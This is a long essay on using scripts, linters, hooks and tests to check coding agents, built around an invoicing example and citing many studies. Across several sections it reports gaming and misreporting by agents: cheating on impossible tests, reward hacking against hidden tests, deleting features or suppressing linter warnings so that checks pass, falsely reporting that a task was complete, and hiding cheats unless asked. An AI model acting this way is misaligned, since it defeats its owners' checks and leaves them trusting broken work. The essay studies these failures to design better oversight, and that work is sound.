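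Computed results can also help a model that already has all the rows it needs. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding computed statistics to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 40 points in such cases. The models tested had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the gain may be smaller for frontier models.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combined code with reading. Their system stores the long text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length, its beginning and a way to access it. The model writes code to examine the text and cut it into pieces. That code can call a model on each piece, store the answers in variables and combine them.

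The table compares this with other methods on one part of OOLONG, where the model has to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same data but asks for every pair of entries that meets a condition. Missing pairs and wrongly included pairs both lower the score.

| Method | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading everything | 44.0 | 0.1 |
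| GPT-5, code that cannot call a model | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, code that calls GPT-5 mini | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, data in the prompt | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, data in a file | 48.0 | 6.5 |

Code alone did worse than reading on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues found that without further model calls, their system had to use keywords to sort the questions. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone helped a great deal, probably because matching the pairs is mechanical and the full list is very long to write out without code.

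The OOLONG part of this experiment had only 50 tasks, so the rise from 44 to 56 points amounts to about six tasks and could be partly luck. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be explained by luck.

More levels of recursive calls don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, adding a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the code the model wrote. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and badly formatted answers.

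In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens from the same part of OOLONG. It averaged about 46 when it read the text directly, and fell below 20 on the longest texts. It averaged 70.3 in Claude Code, where it could split the file and process it with scripts, and 74.8 in Volt, Ehrlich and Blackman's own agent.

Some right answers in these tests came from memory. In one run, Opus 4.6 identified the public dataset behind the questions and wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions to the published labels. Ehrlich and Blackman excluded tasks where they found this in an agent's reasoning, but they had no reasoning to inspect for runs where the model only read the text. A model could not recall answers this way for a company's private invoices.

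Later models read better. Agentpedia reports GraphWalks results from Anthropic's system card. GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace connections through a network described in text. At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens, so even the better model lost accuracy as the text grew.

### How a script can give a wrong answer

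A script can accurately apply the wrong condition. When Pandey and colleagues tested their full system, the user asked for a count of all flakes, but in 12 of 60 runs the agent counted a shorter list of only possible single-layer flakes. Each count was correct for the list it used. The researchers could find the mistake because the log recorded which list the agent had counted. They could not have found it from the count alone.

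The agent may also run a correct script on the wrong file. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), agents had to find the relevant data among hundreds of files, and even the best ones chose wrongly in nearly 20 percent of tasks.

In the invoice check, a wrong condition could be easy or hard to notice. If the database stores discounts separately from the lines, the script will flag every discounted invoice, and the owner will soon see why. But if the agent decides that one-cent differences are harmless rounding and changes the script to ignore them, the script will approve invoice 1042, even though the owner wanted to find missing cents.

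Scripts can also skip rows. Suppose some invoice totals have a thousands separator, such as "125,000". Python can't convert that text to a whole number, so the script stops with an error. An agent might get past the error by changing the script to skip any row it can't convert. The script would then skip only large invoices, where a mistake could cost the most, and report no problems with them.

A model may not notice that a script's result is wrong. When Song and colleagues gave models false totals that pointed to the wrong answer, Qwen followed them in 92.8 percent of tasks and Gemma in every task. The experiment tested whether the models used the totals, so following them was the intended behaviour. But a model that relies this heavily on a script's output offers little protection against a bad script.

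### Planted errors and row counts

A row count can reveal skipped rows. If the database holds 10,000 invoices and the script reports 9,963, 37 went unchecked. The expected count has to come from a source other than the script, such as the database. A good script also lists the rows it couldn't read. In Volt, for example, the software retries any item whose result has the wrong format and records it as failed if the retries don't work.

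Row counts can't reveal a wrong condition in a script. For example, a script that wrongly ignores one-cent differences still processes every row. The owner can test for this kind of fault by planting known errors in a copy of the data and checking whether the script reports them, which is mutation testing applied to data instead of code.

| Error planted in the copy | A script will miss it if it |
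|---|---|
| A total that is one cent too high | ignores small differences |
| A wrong total written as "125,000" | skips amounts it can't read |
| Invoice 1042 and its lines entered again as 01042 | compares invoice numbers as exact text |
| A line for an invoice that doesn't exist | goes through only the invoices |

The script above would report the first error and stop at the second, but it would miss the last two. The owner may not have thought of those two until writing the list, so planting errors can also help clarify the condition.

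Planting one error of each kind in the data tests a script well, because the script treats every row of that kind the same way. The same test is much weaker evidence about a model that reads the rows, since the model could catch one error and miss an identical one 5,000 rows later.

*SleuthBench* (2026) tests whether agents choose the right analysis. The researchers edited tables of 1,000 rows so that each contained a known pattern, then gave agents the table, a question and a Python tool. They concluded that the benchmark remains challenging for current models, so an agent that can run code may still look for the wrong thing.

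### Judgements that a script cannot make

A model or a person needs to read the text for judgements such as whether a customer is being sarcastic, which simple scripts can't reliably detect. A script that searches for "great" would count "Great, you've charged me twice again" as praise. Treating the word as a sign of a complaint wouldn't work either, because it is sincere in other messages.

A program can still do the counting separately. In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026), a study of social media posts, all the models got worse at numerical questions beyond 500 posts, while the larger ones lost little accuracy on yes-or-no questions. A program can therefore call a model once for each complaint, store a yes or no, and add up the answers. Each call contains only the instruction and one complaint, so the instruction stays close to the text and the model doesn't have to keep a total.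 Volt works this way, and *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026) describes similar features in the database services Google BigQuery and Databricks, though they can be slow on large tables.

When a script adds up a model's judgements, the total is only as good as those judgements. Suppose 200 of 10,000 complaints are sarcastic. A model that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 180 sarcastic complaints and 490 sincere ones. The script will correctly add these up to 670, more than three times the true number. Checking the format of each answer won't reveal these errors, but the owner can estimate both error rates by labelling a random sample of complaints by hand.

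Some texts are also hard to divide into rows. The other part of OOLONG uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, a group storytelling game played with dice. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or decide that an event never happened, so a single line can be impossible to classify alone. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and let it run code on these transcripts, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it just read them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) tells its agent to answer such questions with code only if it is completely sure the method will work, and otherwise to print the transcript and read it.

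## What external checks cannot do, and what better models change

Robert C. Martin's advice to enforce rules with external tools works only if someone can state the constraint exactly, the tool checks that same constraint, the agent can't switch the tool off, and work that passes the check is correct. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### Constraints that are hard to state exactly

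Suppose the owner of the invoicing program adds the rule "keep the interface simple". An automated check could reject any screen with more than six buttons, but the agent could move half the buttons into a menu, which might make the screen harder to use. The owner could also limit the number of menus or clicks, but each limit would leave other ways to make the interface complicated.

Anthropic describes this problem in a post about building websites and applications with agents. The engineer found it hard to get consistent answers about whether a page was beautiful, so had a separate model score each page on four qualities, including originality and craft. The designs generally improved, but the scores were still a model's judgement, and the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs, which looked more alike when the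 criteria included a phrase about "museum quality".

A program also can't check a rule that nobody has written down. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), 69.9 percent of instruction files covered implementation details, but only 14.5 percent covered security.

### Checks that enforce the wrong rule

Suppose the owner asks the agent to turn "ask before deleting data" into a hook. The agent takes "data" to mean customer records, so it writes a hook that requires approval only for deletions from the customer table. The hook works every time, but the agent later deletes old invoices without asking. The owner may be worse off than with no hook, because they believe the rule is in force and have less reason to watch the agent.

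Dhuri's experiment included a similar misreading. One rule in the rules file was to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from, for example, charging a customer twice. Another was to do exactly what the task required, and the tasks did not require such keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex CLI, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had added did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

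The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own view of which instruction should take priority, so Codex CLI's choice was arguably reasonable. The 11 steps also come from only four repositories, where later steps built on the first. But an owner who shared Dhuri's view would have received the wrong program along with passing tests.

Rules written by specialists can also be wrong. Wynter compared the commercial checker's verdicts with those of a separate scoring program in 748 runs and found 39 disagreements. In 24 of these, the checker missed a defect, 14 times because of gaps in two of its rules. In the other 15, it reported a defect that the scoring program had marked as fixed, four times because of an error in a rule.

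### When one model writes both the work and the check

If the same model writes the code and the check, the check is partly self-review, because the model chose what to test. Linter rules and hooks can be circular in this way, just as tests can.

Let *m* be the chance that the model misreads a request, and *s* the chance that the check contains the same misreading when it does. Then:

share of requests where misread work passes = *ms*

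Suppose the model misreads 10 percent of requests. If it writes the check in the same session, *s* is probably close to 1, so wrong work passes on nearly 10 percent of requests. If the check came from someone who independently misread 10 percent of requests, wrong work would pass on at most 1 percent. If a second model wrote the check, the rate would probably be in between, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

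Agents can also build their assumptions into a test through mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a system. If the invoicing program gets tax rates from an outside service, a mock of that service returns whatever the agent thinks the real one would. The test is informative only if the mock matches the real service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36 percent of test commits by agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of those by others. Within the same repository, the figures were 36 and 28 percent.

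The owner can make a shared misreading less likely by having a person or a new session write the check from the original request, without seeing the code. Checking against a published standard or the old program's output is better still, because both existed before the agent read the request.

The owner should also review the check, and can do so without reading its code if the agent lists ten example actions and whether the hook would allow each one. The owner would immediately notice the mistake about deletions on seeing "Delete an invoice from 2019: allowed". After the owner approves the check, it should go in a file that the agent can't edit. Wynter's agents, for example, could read the project's rule files but not change them.

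### Checks that the agent can get around

Many linters let a programmer turn off a rule for one line by adding a comment. This is useful for false alarms, such as the whole-cents linter's complaint about `discount_rate`. But an agent that can write code can also add the comment to a line that does store money as a decimal. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' changes sometimes lowered the number of warnings by moving, removing or suppressing the flagged code without fixing the underlying problem. The owner can have a program list every new suppression comment, and can require a person to approve each one.

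There is less evidence that agents routinely weaken tests in accepted work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) from 391 Java repositories. Compared with human changes of the same size, agent-assisted changes had 24 to 30 percent lower odds of modifying tests and 23 to 49 percent lower odds of deleting them. They were also more likely to add tests. However, projects may have rejected changes that tampered with tests, and the data don't include rejected changes.

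*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. The tests contradicted either the task description or each other, so agents could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7 percent), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8 percent) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7 percent). The agents left no edited tests in any of these runs, so write-protecting the test files would not have stopped the cheating.

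Written advice worked well here. On 60 of the tasks, one sentence forbidding this behaviour cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 cases to 1. A notice that the session was recorded, or that someone would review it, cut the cheating to between 6 and 8 cases.

Ghosh also found that the agents disclosed all 55 of the cheats studied when asked for a final report. Without such a request, Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of their 52 cheats in the text they wrote while working. A harness should therefore ask for a report at the end of a job, even though other studies show that such reports are often wrong.

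### Work that passes the check but is still wrong

Suppose the linter rejects `discount: float`, and the agent replaces it with `discount_cents: int = int(0.88)`. Python's `int` drops everything after the decimal point, so the program stores 0 and the customer gets no discount. The linter still accepts the line because the field has the right type and name.

Tests have the same weakness on a larger scale. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the results and filter the groups. The written specification required all of this. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones.

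The difference tended to be larger in bigger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The researchers call the whole difference reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. Some of it is probably ordinary unfinished work, such as features that work separately but don't share data properly.

An agent can also pass a check by deleting the code that failed it. Some of Wynter's agents removed a feature instead of repairing it, and the table shows how many of 125 runs ended this way.

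| Model | Working alone | With the checker, but no check for deleted files | With the full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Fable, the largest of the three models, deleted features the most when working alone. It would have scored 80 percent in that condition, instead of 45 percent, if the researchers had checked only whether the defect was gone.

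The check for deleted files greatly reduced the problem, but it detected only missing or emptied files. Across all conditions, agents made 21 Python repairs that kept the file but removed the new behaviour from it. Wynter suggests extending the check to deleted functions. Checks often develop this way, with each new rule covering a failure somebody has already seen.

### Instruction files that grow and go out of date

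*Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends improving the instructions or checks whenever a problem recurs. This is sensible, but it adds rules without removing any. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in files from 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226 percent over its life, and the median file ended with 39. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67 percent did so when someone rewrote most of the file at once. Files grew faster after such rewrites than before them.

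Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added a rule. A rule is easy to add after something goes wrong, but removing it safely requires knowing what it prevents. Testing the rules one at a time isn't enough, because if two rules prevent the same mistake, each looks unnecessary while the other is there. Testing every combination of 39 rules would take about 550 billion trials.

Chakrabarti found that maintainers are less likely to delete a rule as it gets older, and estimates that they would never individually delete 74.5 percent of rules. If they added five rules with each commit, the file would keep growing by nearly four rules per commit until someone rewrote it. If every rule instead had a 10 percent chance of deletion at each commit, the file would level off at about 50 rules.

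A long instruction file can lose its last rules without warning. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Codex by default cuts off its combined instruction files at 32 KiB, roughly 32,000 characters of English, so a rule after that point never reaches the model.

One remedy is to record the reason for each rule in a comment that maintainers can see but the agent following the rules cannot. Chakrabarti tested this in a simulation where models maintained an instruction file for 51 rounds. Without comments, the files ended with about three times as many instructions as they needed. With comments, they ended at almost the minimum size. Agents met 44 percent of the hidden constraints with either kind of file, so the extra instructions had no benefit. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions in real files record a reason.

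Using a stronger model to maintain the file made the growth worse. In a shorter test without comments, Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference list, Sonnet 5 with 3.1 times and Opus 5 with 6.7 times.

Other instruction files are out of date because nobody updates them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of these files had never changed after the first commit. To test the effect, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects where the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file asked for messages to be written with `print`, but the code used Python's logging tools.

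When agents added a feature, 90.1 percent of their choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2 percent of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to follow the file's convention, and in 17 of those the code no longer passed the tests that came with the project. The tests were a useful external check because they caught damage from following a written rule.

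Xu and Wu reversed the result by telling the agent, in a sentence added to the user's instruction file, to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent.

This works only when the file, rather than the code, is out of date, as was always the case in the experiment. If the owner of the invoicing program has just introduced the whole-cents rule and the older code still uses decimals, an agent following the same sentence would keep using decimals. The request to report conflicts is safer, because the owner can then decide whether the file or the code is right. With the sentence in place, both agents reported conflicts in every run.

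A linter rule can also go out of date, and it may then do more harm than an outdated line of advice, because the agent can't finish until its code passes.

### False alarms and repeated repairs

As models get better at following a rule, a larger share of a linter's warnings will be false alarms. Suppose a linter catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of correct edits. If an agent breaks the rule in 1 percent of its edits, then 10,000 edits produce 95 real warnings and about 50 false ones. If a better model breaks the rule in only 0.1 percent of edits, the linter produces about 10 real warnings and about 50 false ones. More than 80 percent of its warnings are now wrong, although the linter hasn't changed. In Dhuri's study, all 31 places that checkers flagged in the agents' code were false alarms.

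False alarms do more damage with agents than with people who can ignore them, because agents often change correct code in response. Agents may also change correct code when nothing has been flagged. When Wynter asked agents to review changes that contained no defects, they edited the code in 64 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. Agents given the checker, which reported nothing to fix, made no edits, but they had been told only to fix its findings, so the instructions may explain the difference.

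Each round of repair also costs money. The checker raised the average cost of a change from $0.06 to $0.17 for Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 for Fable 5.1, partly because some runs needed a second session. But Sonnet with the checker was much cheaper than Fable without it, and repaired twice as many changes. A harness also needs to limit the number of repair rounds, since an agent that can't satisfy a mistaken rule could otherwise keep trying indefinitely.

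### The argument that better models will make checks unnecessary

According to Anthropic, each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions can quickly go out of date. In the project on websites and applications, a harness for Claude Opus 4.5 split the work into short stages, and a second agent tested the program after each one. This harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the stages and kept one round of testing at the end. That testing was a waste of money on tasks the new model could do reliably, but it still found missing features in harder tasks, such as a record button that didn't record sound.

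The testing agent was itself a model, and checks of that kind are the easiest for better models to replace. Training can improve self-checking, as it did for mathematical proofs, and Gemma 4 31B followed its formatting rules almost perfectly over 25 turns. If this progress continues, many checks that compensate for poor judgement or forgotten instructions will become unnecessary.

Some rates of cheating are also falling. *Reward Hacking* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's published report on the model's test results. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for Opus 4.6. When the models were instructed not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0 and 37.5 percent, respectively. Ghosh's rate of 2.8 percent for the later Opus 5.5 is much lower, but the tasks differed, so the difference may not reflect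 an improvement.

However, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that reward hacking on coding benchmarks was far more common in newer models than in older ones. Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark fell from 91.2 to 82.0 percent under stricter conditions. The GPT models showed no similar rise in reward hacking. More capable models are probably better both at finding shortcuts and at doing the work honestly, so the trend may depend on how developers train them. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but even the strongest had one.

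Harnesses have not generally become simpler either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured the built-in instructions and tool descriptions that five coding agents send to their models. Between the earliest and latest versions captured, this text grew in four of them, by 1.4 times in Gemini CLI and 7.8 times in Codex, and shrank by almost a quarter in OpenCode. In two of the products, much of the growth came from tool descriptions, so this is weak evidence that the models need more rules. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, whose agents wrote all of its code, found that its hardest problems were now in designing the agents' environment, feedback and controls.

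Better models also do more work, so fewer mistakes per edit may not mean fewer mistakes in total. If a better agent breaks a rule a tenth as often per edit but makes ten times as many edits, the owner is about as likely to find a violation as before.

### Why human programmers use linters

Programmers used linters for decades before they had coding agents, even though they understood the rules, because people occasionally break rules they know when they are thinking about something else. A linter takes seconds to run, and it lets a colleague confirm that the code follows the rule without rereading every line or trusting the person who wrote it. These reasons apply to any programmer who makes occasional mistakes, however skilled.

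Breunig (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The State of Context Engineering*. When Breunig proposed a book on preparing instructions for models, the publisher asked how they could know it wouldn't be obsolete within weeks. Breunig answered that giving clear and consistent instructions will always be difficult, since people still struggle to do it with their coworkers. This is a good argument that better models won't solve the problem of vague or contradictory constraints. It is a weaker argument for linters, which also depend on somebody stating the rule clearly.

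Breunig describes the job as knowing when to be probabilistic and when to be deterministic, which means using a process that gives the same result every time. sklar.rocks' *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) suggests one way to decide. The result often has to be exact, but many ways of reaching it are acceptable, so a model can choose how to write the program while tested tools carry out the operations that must give the same result each time. For the invoicing program, the agent can decide how to organise the discount code, but a program should add up the totals.

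A separate model sometimes works better than a deterministic check. In Ghosh's study, fixed rules caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while a separate model caught all 55. Each wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. A model can recognise forms of cheating that nobody has written a rule for.

The owner can find out whether a check is still useful by letting it record violations for a month without blocking anything. If a spacing linter finds nothing, the owner can remove it, since a missed spacing error does little harm. The approval step for deletions is different, because one mistake could destroy customer records. Even if the agent asked for approval properly 1,000 times in a row, it could plausibly still fail as often as 3 times in 1,000.
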